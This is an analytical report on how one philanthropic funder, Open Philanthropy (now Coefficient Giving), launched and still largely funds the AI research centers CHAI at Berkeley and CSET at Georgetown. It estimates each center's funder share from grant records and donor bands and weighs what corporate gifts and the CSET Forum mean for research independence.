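# Funding dependence and independence of AI research centers founded by a single philanthropic funder

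## How one funder launched two AI centers, and what independence means

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University study artificial intelligence and its risks. CHAI opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell and does technical research on building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. CSET opened in Washington in 2019 and does policy research, mainly for government, on what AI and other new technologies mean for security. The centers differ in method, audience and size, but money from the same founding funder, Open Philanthropy, made both launches possible. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organization that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook,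 and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Both centers began because one donor judged them worth funding. Whether they still need that donor is a separate question from whether that need affects what their researchers study, find and say in public.

### Berkeley, 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. Russell was already prominent as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Seven other researchers at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan joined the plan. Their possible topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their behavior, and the problem of giving a machine goals that depend on terms nobody can define completely, such as "health".

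Open Philanthropy's stated reasons were mostly about building the field of AI safety. It thought a well-funded center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move into it, and would help establish it as a normal part of computer science. Open Philanthropy had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very commonly included funding new academic centers. It also wanted to support Russell himself, because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried it most.

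Russell had about $2.1 million from other funders: $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk; $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. But he had already committed most of it or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. That decision was months away and competition was strong, so Open Philanthropy did not wait for it. It also said it knew of no other funder who would consider substantial support in the near future.

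This is good evidence that CHAI would not have opened in 2016 without the grant, but weaker evidence that no other donor would ever have come forward, because it reflects only what one funder knew at the time. The grant averages about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, accurately described the grant as the center's primary funding, but CHAI needed other donors from the outset to reach the size its founder had in mind.

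### Georgetown, 2019

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for CSET, about ten times the CHAI grant. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Georgetown University wrote in its launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, that it had won the center over several other top-25 universities. So the plan for CSET probably existed before it had a host university, whereas CHAI was built around a professor already at Berkeley.

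Open Philanthropy set out its case for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to act on AI more and more often, through spending and regulation, and thought the results would depend on details that nobody could yet foresee, so good advice to policymakers looked valuable. It also argued that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. This argument drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had paid for outreach about the report. It worried that CSET might prompt regulation too early, but was reassured because it believed the center shared its caution.

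None of this obliged CSET to agree with its funder. But the funder already had opinions about the center's subject and had written them down, so outsiders can compare them with the center's later work.

The grant also depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left, though the funding continued under his successors after he did. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, a late-2025 ChinaTalk interview with the center's new head, interviewer Jordan Schneider theorized that CSET exists only because of Matheny. Schneider argued that the funders had not been thinking about China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. This is an observer's guess, but if he is right, the researcher influenced the donor.

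Staff of the recipient institutions reviewed both of the funder's accounts before publication. The accounts are unusually frank for a grantmaker, but they may leave out details that either side wanted to keep private.

### From a fortune to a research budget

Moskovitz and Tuna fund both centers indirectly, by giving to their private foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation. It received $801 million in contributions in the year to June 2024 and ended that year with $7.94 billion in assets, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The foundation has no full-time staff to decide where the money goes. Open Philanthropy's employees investigated possible grants and recommended them. In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in grants of its own choosing.

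Good Ventures then pays the university. Its tax filing for the year to June 2023, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists $17,890,000 to Georgetown University for CSET, plus $1,180,000 for a CSET project on finding risky biotechnology research. Together these made up about 6 percent of the grants the foundation paid that year. Georgetown is the legal recipient, and when Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2021, CSET reported that the funder had completed the agreements with university officials. Finally, the university passes the money to the center internally.

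The university puts some distance between donor and researcher because it has its own rules on employment and academic freedom. The split between Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy adds very little, and a center assessing who might withdraw its money can count the two as one donor. Tuna chaired both of Open Philanthropy's main boards and Moskovitz sat on both. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that the couple accounted for most of the organization's grantmaking and covered its operating costs. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* confirms that they hold the same seats today. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, the organization says that for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures.

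In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz did not hire a research staff inside their own foundation because they wanted one that other donors could use too. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

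### Four kinds of independence

Financial independence is a center's ability to survive if its donor stops giving. It is usually measured by funder share, the percentage of the center's total funding that comes from one donor over a stated period. This measure is rough because it leaves out how long the donor has committed to give. A center that gets 60 percent of its money from a donor with four years left on a commitment may be safer than one that gets 40 percent from a donor who decides each year whether to renew.

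Independence of agenda concerns who picks the research questions. A think tank can reach every conclusion honestly and still spend ten years on problems that interest its donor while neglecting others that matter more to the public. When people ask whether someone "bought" a study, most are asking about independence of conclusions, which concerns who decides the findings.

Independence of public position is the freedom of staff to criticize the donor or its allies, and it is the easiest of the four kinds to overlook. It matters here because the funder has had ties to AI companies that both centers might be expected to judge.

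A hypothetical institute for river ecology gets nine-tenths of its budget from the heir to a fertilizer fortune. The director picks every project, and nobody in the heir's office sees a report before it is published. When the institute publishes a finding that the heir's favorite cleanup method does not work, it faces no consequences. The institute is independent in its agenda and conclusions. But it would close within months if the heir lost interest, and none of its scientists attends the hearing when the town debates a limit on fertilizer.

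### How a donor can affect research

A donor has the most freedom before any research begins, when it chooses whom to fund. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), adapted from Open Philanthropy's guidance to its grant staff, recommends finding people who share the funder's key goals and letting them work out the details. Both launches fit that approach. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for his focus on the risks it cared about, and it thought Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum. CSET's founding team also included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who became the center's head in 2025.

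When people picked in this way later agree with their donor, the donor may have chosen them because they already agreed (a selection effect). Comparing what researchers wrote before and after the grant can test this. If the views in their earlier and later writing match, the money did not change them, though it still influenced the public debate by giving them a staff and an audience. A center's staff also may not share the views for which its leaders were selected. Toner told ChinaTalk that she comes from the AI safety community but that most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI with general human-level ability is coming soon. The team's published work would be better evidence of its views than its director's description.

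A donor's choice of topics is easier to see, at least when the donor attaches money to a project, as with the biotechnology grant in the foundation's tax filing. It is harder to tell who thought of the topic. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, in many cases the funder heard of a possible grant from other people working on the same cause, but program officers were more likely to seek out grants when they had a specific project in mind. Dated research plans and early drafts of proposals would show whether the funder or the center suggested the topic first. The hardest projects to trace are those a center never proposed because it guessed that nobody would pay for them, since they leave no written record.

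The prospect of renewal can also affect a center's independence. Open Philanthropy asked its grant staff to make measurable predictions about each grant, and Levine wrote that it tracked these internally and used them when deciding whether to renew. It had stopped publishing them by 2019, but the CHAI prediction is public. The funder gave a 50 percent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Nothing is wrong with that target, but a center that knows whose opinion matters has a reason to seek their approval. If this incentive affected researchers, their topics or tone should shift as a grant nears its end and shift back after a renewal. A refusal to renew soon after an unwelcome finding would be stronger evidence. An outsider can learn almost nothing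 from a long run of renewals, because a center could earn them by doing excellent work or by pleasing the funder.

Self-censorship means holding back a finding or opinion for fear of losing support, without anyone having asked. The donor may never learn of it and might not want it. Grant records cannot reveal it, but anonymous surveys, abandoned drafts, or testimony from former employees might. So might a change in what people say after they move to a job with a different funder. All of these sources have weaknesses. Former employees sometimes have grievances, for example, and current staff have reasons to be discreet.

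The crudest way for a donor to influence a center is to interfere directly, by demanding a change, blocking a publication or having someone removed. Direct interference is also the most likely to leave proof, in emails, edited drafts or contract terms that let the donor approve work before release. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant agreements generally covered confidentiality, check-ins, public write-ups, legal matters, and a preference that researchers share their data and set out their analysis in advance. None of these terms gives the funder a veto over findings, and setting out the analysis in advance makes it harder for anyone to distort a result later. But Karnofsky was describing general practice a year before CHAI opened, so the signed agreements for the two centers would be better evidence.

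### General support and the renewal problem

General support is a grant that a center may spend on any of its work, rather than only on one project. It protects the center's independence by letting the director drop an unproductive study, start one the donor has never heard of, or keep paying a researcher whose only result that year is an awkward one, without asking permission.

Open Philanthropy favored this way of giving mainly because its decision-makers knew less than the people they funded. *Projects, People and Processes*, a 2017 essay now published by Coefficient Giving, argues that the person with final say over a grant usually knows much less than the program officer, who in turn knows much less than the organization seeking the money. Levine therefore wrote of giving the right people "no-strings-attached support". That phrase is slightly too strong, because he also wrote that the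 funder might make money conditional on particular people staying in control of the work. When Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $8 million in general support in January 2021, it stated that the money was particularly for work on security and AI. A stated preference does not bind a center as a contract does, but a center that hopes for another grant will notice it.

Restrictions on grants constrain some centers more than others. Levine described what grantmakers call fungibility. If a well-funded organization would have done a project anyway, a grant for that project in effect pays for something else. A center with many donors can therefore keep control of its agenda by spending its flexible money on work that its restricted grants don't cover. A center whose only donor restricts its grants has no flexible money to move, so general support matters most to the centers that depend most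 on a single funder.

The center cannot decide whether it will get another grant, so the donor keeps control over its future even after giving up control over its month-to-month work. Long commitments reduce that control, and both launch grants ran for five years. Levine said CSET needed a firm commitment because expertise takes time to develop and the center had to recruit key people. Yet the funder and CSET were negotiating again well before the five years were up. The $8 million came two years after the launch, and the larger increase followed later in 2021.

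As early as 2015, Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky warned that providing too much of an organization's funding can make it dependent, and added that organizations with more diverse funding are generally in a better position. In the same essay, he explained that, other things being equal, Open Philanthropy was less interested in funding work that interested other funders. Both positions are sensible, but they are in tension. A donor who looks for work that nobody else will fund will often end up as the only donor, and the center it creates must then raise money from funders who had passed over the subject.

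## Grant records and donor lists: how far CSET has diversified

In September 2026, CSET's *Funding Policy* listed 29 donors besides Open Philanthropy, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than half of the 29 had each given less than $200,000 in total, so the number of donors is a poor guide to how much CSET depends on any one of them. Up to the end of 2023, CSET published enough detail for outsiders to calculate that Open Philanthropy had supplied more than four-fifths of its money. The lists have since become vaguer, and the latest list of yearly gifts does not include Open Philanthropy.

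### Four grants from Open Philanthropy

After the $55 million launch grant of January 2019 and the $8 million grant of January 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $38,920,000 over three years for general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the same amount and dates the award to August 2021. Open Philanthropy then added $3,330,000 over three years for a project on dual-use research in the biosciences, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good. The four grants total $105.25 million, of which only the $3.33 million was for a specific project.

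CSET's own figures match the funder's. In 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The August grant and the biosciences grant add up to $42.25 million, so the announcement probably covered both.

Open Philanthropy's pages on CSET show no later grant to the center. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 in December 2021 and $239,061 in 2022 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, but did not name CSET. Counting both grants would raise the total by less than half a percent.

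### The funder share up to 2023

In its annual report for that year, CSET (2023) placed Open Philanthropy in a donor band of $100 million or more and twelve other donors in five lower bands. Adding up the bottom of each donor's band gives the least those twelve could have given together, and adding up the tops gives the most.

| Donor band | Donors | If each gave the minimum | If each gave the maximum |
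|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $6,000,000 | 3 | $3,000,000 | $18,000,000 |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 4 | $800,000 | $1,999,996 |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | 2 | $30,000 | $399,998 |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | 1 | $2,500 | $14,999 |
| Total | 12 | $4,832,500 | $22,414,991 |

If Open Philanthropy gave exactly $100 million, its share was between 82 percent (100 ÷ (100 + 22.41)) and 95 percent (100 ÷ (100 + 4.83)).

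Grant records narrow the range. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* entries show that Hewlett, one of the three donors in the table's highest band, had awarded CSET $5.3 million by the end of 2023. Using that figure instead of Hewlett's band, and $105.25 million for Open Philanthropy, puts Open Philanthropy's share between 83 and 92 percent. The share could be slightly lower, because CSET's 2021 announcement also thanked Georgetown and the Public Interest Technology University Network for their support, and neither is on the 2023 list.

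These percentages cover everything CSET had raised since 2019, so they change slowly. If Open Philanthropy had stopped giving in 2023 and other donors had given $10 million every year afterwards, its share of the lifetime total would stay above half until 2032 or 2033. A yearly share would be more useful, but CSET has never published the figures needed to calculate one.

### Wider bands in 2024

CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) moved Open Philanthropy into a band labeled "$10,000,000+" and widened the next band to run from $1 million to $9,999,999. The calculation no longer works because Open Philanthropy's share could be anywhere from 18 percent to nearly 100 percent. The low figure assumes that it gave exactly $10 million and that the 19 other donors gave a combined $44.9 million, the most their bands allow. The high figure is possible because Open Philanthropy's band has no upper limit.

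The 2023 report shows that the real amount is above $100 million. Combining the grant records with the 2024 donation bands puts the lifetime share between about 70 and 95 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from four donors who could each have given from $1 million to almost $10 million.

The 2024 list includes seven new donors, who together had given between about $280,000 and $1.5 million. Georgetown University's *Financial Operations Manager, Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a 2024 job notice, put the center's budget at $14 million a year, from more than ten current gifts and grants. Even $1.5 million would have covered about a tenth of one year's budget. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an existing donor, moved up into the band that starts at $1 million.

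### The missing name in 2025

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists only gifts made in 2025. The list does not include Open Philanthropy under either its old or new name. The top band, $1 million or more, contains Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) and an individual, Craig Falls.

Two donors gave at least $1 million each, four at least $100,000, three at least $15,000 and four at least $1,000, for a minimum total of $2,449,000. CSET's "more than $100 million" for 2019 to 2025 averages about $14.3 million a year, close to the budget in the job notice. The minimum from listed donors is about 17 percent of an average year's funding.

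CSET did not necessarily lose the other 83 percent. The top band in the 2025 report has no upper limit, and although the funding policy places both Falls and Google.org below $10 million, the year's gifts could still have reached $24.4 million. These figures don't show whether CSET completely replaced its founding funder in 2025 or had barely started to.

Open Philanthropy may have been absent because CSET was still spending money awarded in 2021, because the two organizations were between grants, or because the funder had decided to stop funding the center.

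At least for 2025, the evidence best supports the explanation that CSET was still spending older grants. CSET said in 2021 that the grants would cover the years through 2025, and a list of gifts made in 2025 could easily leave out an award made four years earlier. Good Ventures also paid $17.89 million in the year to June 2023, more than the budget Georgetown advertised in 2024. If the center's spending in 2023 was close to that budget, it could have carried several million dollars forward.

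CSET's hiring and new work also suggest that it did not suddenly run out of money. A recruitment notice, CSET's *Strategic Engagement Specialist*, describes the center as "100% grant and gift funded", so without reserves or new gifts it would have had to cut back quickly. Instead, it brought in a new director of analysis in the fall of 2025, and Toner told ChinaTalk late that year that it was hiring someone to work on frontier AI. It began a new data project, ATLAS, as 2026 began. CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* shows that it was still recruiting for a senior research post in September 2026.

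Hiring is weaker evidence of growth than a headcount, since new staff may only replace people who left. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021 and 63 in 2023. Its next two annual reports give no total for either staff or budget, so it could have shrunk considerably without those reports showing it.

It is not yet known whether Coefficient Giving will fund CSET for the years after 2025. CSET's funding policy still uses its funder's old name, Open Philanthropy, although CSET has revised the page to include donors from 2025. A new grant would probably have been made under the new name, so the old one is a small hint that no new grant had arrived by September 2026. But CSET might not have updated the name, and funders do not always publish grants promptly. Good Ventures' tax filings for the years to June 2025 and June 2026 should partly answer the question, because a private foundation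 has to list the grants it pays. A payment in the later year would suggest a renewal or a longer schedule than CSET described in 2021. If there is no payment in either year, the founding money had stopped arriving by mid-2024, and CSET was relying on reserves and other donors.

Dewey Murdick, CSET's director in 2023, wrote in that year's report that the center would diversify its funding in 2024. In an undated job notice, *Director of Communications and Strategic Engagement*, CSET sought someone to develop "a diverse and balanced range of income sources", including corporate giving. One would expect such plans from a center whose main donor was leaving, but also from any sensible center with a grant due to end in 2025.

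### Smaller grants from other foundations

Among the other donors, the Hewlett Foundation has the clearest funding record because it publishes the length of each grant. In November 2019 it gave $2 million over 24 months for CSET's CyberAI program, which studies how AI affects cyberattacks and defenses. In March 2022 it gave the program another $3 million over 36 months. Each grant averages $1 million a year.

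The Hewlett Foundation's later grants were much smaller. It awarded $300,000 over 24 months in December 2023 and $275,000 over 12 months in October 2024. Together, these were worth about $425,000 a year when the CyberAI grant ended in March 2025. Hewlett still supports CSET, which lists it among its 2025 donors at between $100,000 and $999,999. But the foundation, CSET's longest-standing alternative to Open Philanthropy, appears to be giving less than it used to, just when the center needs more from other funders. However, the two recent grants are for CSET as a whole, not just for CyberAI.

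Other foundations have mostly funded work on particular subjects. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* entry lists a $250,000 grant, running from November 2023 to February 2025, for meetings and research on the federal government's use of generative AI. CSET announced a $500,000 grant from the McGovern Foundation for CyberAI work on diverse talent and protecting democratic ideals. The Musk Foundation, the charity of xAI founder Elon Musk, had given between $1 million and $6 million by 2023 but is not listed among the 2025 donors. The NobleReach Foundation had given an amount in the same range by 2023 and gave at least $100,000 more in 2025.

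Replacing Open Philanthropy with grants like these would make CSET less vulnerable to losing any one donor, but could also reduce the center's control over its agenda. ChinaTalk's Schneider discussed the problem with Murdick in *CSET*, an interview from about 2022. Murdick said there was a "firewall" between the funder's priorities and the center's output. Open Philanthropy had no editorial control and did not review hires, he said. Schneider answered that the dynamic is different when only one person writes the check, but conceded that a think tank that needs many checks of $100,000 to $500,000 will struggle to pay for anything unusual.

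His example was the Map of Science, for which CSET sorted about 240 million research articles into clusters so that users could see which fields were growing or attracting military money. Murdick said that few customers would pay for it, even though defense planners would find it useful. He also described giving a researcher, Saif Khan, several years to study the semiconductor industry before policymakers cared much about it. CSET later said its chip research helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Murdick had good reason to praise his main funder, but CSET did carry out these projects, and it is hard to see how it would have financed them with one-year grants of $275,000.

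ATLAS builds on the Map of Science, so CSET is still attempting large data projects. CSET has not disclosed who is paying for ATLAS. If the money comes from new donors, Schneider was too pessimistic about many small funders.

Coefficient Giving also directs money from other donors, so a gift made on its recommendation could appear under another donor's name. The two would then be linked donors, and CSET would be less diversified than its list suggests. No public record shows that this has happened at CSET, but a list of names and giving bands could not rule it out.

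### Money from companies

Murdick told Schneider that CSET took no money from governments or corporations, to avoid conflicts of interest. He said philanthropic money let the center "speak truth to power" instead of answering questions for paying clients.

CSET no longer follows either rule. Its 2024 donor list includes Microsoft, Google Research and the software company Domino Data Lab, as well as the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. In 2025 it added Apple, Nvidia, the defense contractor Leidos and Forterra, which makes self-driving technology for military vehicles. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, is on the September 2026 list but in neither of the last two annual reports, so it probably gave in 2026.

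Most of these gifts are small. The funding policy lists Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft and Scale AI as giving between $15,000 and $199,999 each, and Domino, Forterra and Nvidia as giving less than $15,000 each. Together, the eight have given between $82,500 and about $1.04 million, at most about 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave. The bands are not perfectly reliable. The 2025 report lists Forterra as giving at least $15,000 in that year alone, while the funding policy lists its total as less than that. The difference is small in dollars, but it suggests that CSET either made an error or counts gifts differently in the two documents.

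Google.org gave CSET at least $1 million in 2025, which would cover at least 7 percent of a $14 million budget. Google Research, part of the same company, is also a donor. Google also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose other members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The forum's AI Safety Fund has given CSET between $200,000 and $499,999.

Company money is also more prominent among recent gifts than in the lifetime totals. Google.org, Apple, Forterra, Leidos and Nvidia account for 43 percent of the listed minimum for 2025. Their actual share could be from about 7 to 88 percent, depending mainly on how much Google.org and Craig Falls gave.

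### What CSET Forum members receive

Companies can also pay to join the CSET Forum, a membership program open to foundations and individuals. CSET offers members early access to its reports, blog posts and other products, and direct contact with researchers, including at roundtables. Members at the two higher levels can request private briefings, about three a year at the top level and two at the level below.

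CSET does not state the period, so "a year" is an assumption based on how such memberships usually work. Some members are also invited to private dinners with the executive director. CSET gives the fees only on request, and its donor lists do not show which donors are Forum members.

Early access could be valuable to a company that CSET studies. A chipmaker that reads an analysis of export controls before its competitors or Congress has time to prepare a response. The value depends on whether "early" means an hour or a month, and on whether the text is already final. CSET does not mention any right for members to comment on drafts. Private briefings raise a similar concern, although they may also teach researchers things about an industry that they could not learn from documents.

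### Does company money make CSET more independent?

There is a case that corporate donations make CSET more independent. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, which CSET could lose without dismissing anyone, so the company has almost no financial hold over it. Nvidia sells AI chips, Apple makes consumer devices and Leidos depends largely on government contracts, so their interests differ and they are unlikely to press for the same conclusions or withdraw together. Having some income from industry also puts CSET in a better position to disagree with Coefficient Giving. CSET's policy is to accept money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence, and its conflict-of-interest rules can require staff to step out of a project.

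The opposing argument is that several of the new donors have a direct commercial interest in subjects CSET studies: export controls on chips, the behavior of AI companies and American technology firms' business in China. Open Philanthropy had opinions about AI policy but did not sell chips, and its commitments lasted for years, whereas a company that gives annually can reconsider after each report it dislikes. Even a small donor can matter if staff hope it will give much more later, and CSET has been hiring people to cultivate such relationships. Murdick's original reason for refusing corporate money applies equally well today.

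For most of the companies, the sums are too small to be strong evidence for either case. They do little to reduce CSET's dependence on its founding funder, and the center could easily do without them. The Forum probably matters more, because it gives companies regular contact with the researchers who study them.

Google is the exception, and the size of its 2025 gift is the most important figure to know. The published range includes both $1 million and $9 million. A $1 million gift would make Google.org a useful but replaceable donor, while a $9 million gift would cover well over half of CSET's costs in a typical year and shift its dependence from a philanthropist to a company that builds frontier AI.

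## Grant records: how far CHAI has diversified

Public records show about $21 million in donations for CHAI's work since its launch, about $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. CHAI has no public donor list comparable to CSET's, so the true total is probably higher and Open Philanthropy's share somewhat lower. But CHAI is a small center inside a large university, and the professors who lead it would keep their jobs if the money stopped.

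### Three direct grants

After the launch grant of $5,555,550 in 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 over two years in 2019 for research by CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years so that CHAI could expand its research and student training, and Good Ventures lists the same amount. The three grants total $17,710,796. The funder's average yearly support more than doubled, from $1.11 million under the launch grant to $2.39 million under the renewal.

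Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the renewal in April 2024, apparently increasing it. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, puts Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The three grants now total about $600,000 more, which is probably the amount added.

### Money that reached CHAI through BERI

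The EA Forum figure appears to cover only grants to the university. Open Philanthropy also funded CHAI's work through an intermediary, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organization that supports university researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* explains that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI can hire a web developer or an engineer to work for CHAI without the money passing through the university.

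The 2017 grant of $403,890 paid for contractors and part-time employees to assist CHAI, and for some of BERI's own core staff. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy added $250,000 for machine learning engineers, after conversations with professors and students convinced it that CHAI could make more progress with engineering support. In February 2022 it recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to set up a computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator. Open Philanthropy later gave $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing.

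These four grants total $2,280,050. Open Philanthropy also supported the collaboration in November 2019, but its 2022 notice mentions that grant without giving the amount. Counting only direct grants would therefore miss at least a ninth of the founding funder's support. The gap is wider in some years; the 2022 computing grant alone equals almost half the renewal's yearly average.

The BERI grants also gave the funder more say over spending than the renewal did. Most of the BERI money was for engineers, computers or interns, while CHAI can use the renewal for research and training in general.

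### How much of CHAI's budget the funder covers

The launch grant's yearly average would have covered 56 to 74 percent of the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell had in mind for the first year. The renewal's yearly average is 34 percent of the $7 million he foresaw for later years. On these figures, CHAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy fell by roughly half.

But these were planned budgets, and CHAI's actual spending seems to have stayed far below $7 million. Neither *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) nor *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) gives the center's actual spending. According to figures published elsewhere, CHAI spent about $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending well below plan. It planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022.

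The result reverses when actual spending replaces the plans. The launch grant's yearly average was 67 percent of what CHAI spent in 2020 and 89 percent of what it spent in 2021. The renewal averaged about 130 percent of the 2022 plan, even before the apparent increase in 2024, so Open Philanthropy had gone from funding most of the center to promising more than the center expected to use.

CHAI's reserves for later years also probably came almost entirely from one donor. Around the end of 2021, it had about $11 million in cash and pledges, roughly the size of the renewal alone.

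These spending figures cover only two years and a forecast, and they may leave out what BERI spent on CHAI's behalf. CHAI's costs have probably risen since, because it added three postdocs and two graduate students in the year to April 2023, according to Russell. But the renewal would still cover at least 60 percent of CHAI's budget unless that budget had more than doubled from the 2022 plan.

### After the 2021 renewal

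The five years of the renewal end in 2026. Neither Coefficient Giving nor CHAI appears to have announced another grant to follow it.

CHAI may not have needed one yet. Its $11 million would have lasted a little over six years at the spending rate planned for 2022, into 2028, or closer to five if the center grew. The 2024 update, if it was an increase, suggests that the funder was still willing to support CHAI three years into the term.

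The center was active in mid-2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to a four-day retreat on the California coast in June. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a charity recommendation for entrepreneurs who have pledged to donate, estimated some years earlier that an in-person workshop cost about $1,000 per attendee. At that rate, the 2026 retreat would cost about $250,000. A center about to run out of money would be unlikely to plan such an event unless sponsors or attendees were paying for it.

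### Other donors

In 2016, Russell already had money from the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and DARPA, but it was for his own and his students' research. The largest sum, from Leverhulme, was only $150,000 a year.

The largest later donor on record is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports organizations working on humanity's long-term prospects. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that the fund had given $799,000 to CHAI and another $247,000 to BERI for the two organizations' joint work. EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, had given CHAI just over $120,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. Small gifts add little to the total. CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021) reported $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from online donors.

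In October 2022, six years after its launch, CHAI held what Russell called its first government-funded workshop. The National Science Foundation paid for 51 people to meet and draft a research agenda. Russell had sought a much larger grant from the same agency in 2016, but whether or not he won it, the government did not become CHAI's main funder. Russell (2020) described gifts from organizations and individuals as the center's primary support in *Progress Report*, and did so again in 2022.

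Companies may be among those donors, but readers cannot tell because the 2023 report mentions only "independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective". Gifts can also be hard to trace from the donor's side, because CHAI's *Donate* instructs donors who send a check to make it out to the UC Berkeley Foundation and write the center's name on the memo line.

Counting money through BERI for every donor, Open Philanthropy gave $19.99 million and the other identified donors gave about $1.19 million, so Open Philanthropy's share is roughly 94 percent. Including all of the $2.12 million that Russell had in 2016 lowers it to 86 percent. Gifts from donors whose names are not public would lower it further, but bringing the 94 percent down to half would take almost $19 million, more than ten years of spending at the rate CHAI planned for 2022.

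### Which of these donors are linked

Some donors in this small group are formally separate but share money, advisers or aims, so a center that loses one of them may lose others at the same time.

Founders Pledge is the clearest case of new money given based on a judgment that CHAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had already made. It advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and lists Open Philanthropy's own recommendation first among its reasons for supporting CHAI. On technical AI safety, it defers to Daniel Dewey, who investigated several of Open Philanthropy's grants to CHAI and BERI. It also calls Open Philanthropy its research partner and discloses that Open Philanthropy has given it several unrelated grants. If Dewey had changed his mind about CHAI, both Open Philanthropy's money and the entrepreneurs' might have been at risk.

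The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. A fall in Moskovitz's fortune would not directly reduce what Tallinn can give, so the fund offers CHAI protection against trouble at Good Ventures. It offers less protection if CHAI changes its views. The fund and Open Philanthropy both want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and if CHAI decided those risks were exaggerated, it would be a poor fit for either. EA Funds has the same limitation, since its donors come from a movement in which Open Philanthropy is a leading funder.

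Support from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust would diversify CHAI's funding more than another gift from a donor focused on AI risk, because their money comes from different sources and their aims are broader. But these three account for little of the money that public records connect to the center. CHAI also has few other potential funders within its own field. Longterm Wiki attributes about 55 percent of yearly AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving, though this estimate is rough and the same page elsewhere gives about 60 percent of external funding.

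### Faculty salaries and separate laboratories

CHAI's budget understates the cost of its research. American universities normally pay professors' academic-year salaries regardless of which grants they hold, and CHAI had nine faculty investigators in 2020. Suppose one donor pays a center's entire $2 million budget, while the university pays four professors $250,000 each and they spend half their time on the center's work. The donor provides 100 percent of the center's budget, but 80 percent of the research's total cost when the university's $500,000 is included.

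These salaries also make the center less vulnerable. Russell and his Berkeley co-investigators Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were professors there before CHAI opened, and could continue their research without the center. Tenured professors can criticize a donor without risking their salary. CHAI's administrative staff, postdocs and BERI-funded engineers don't have this protection.

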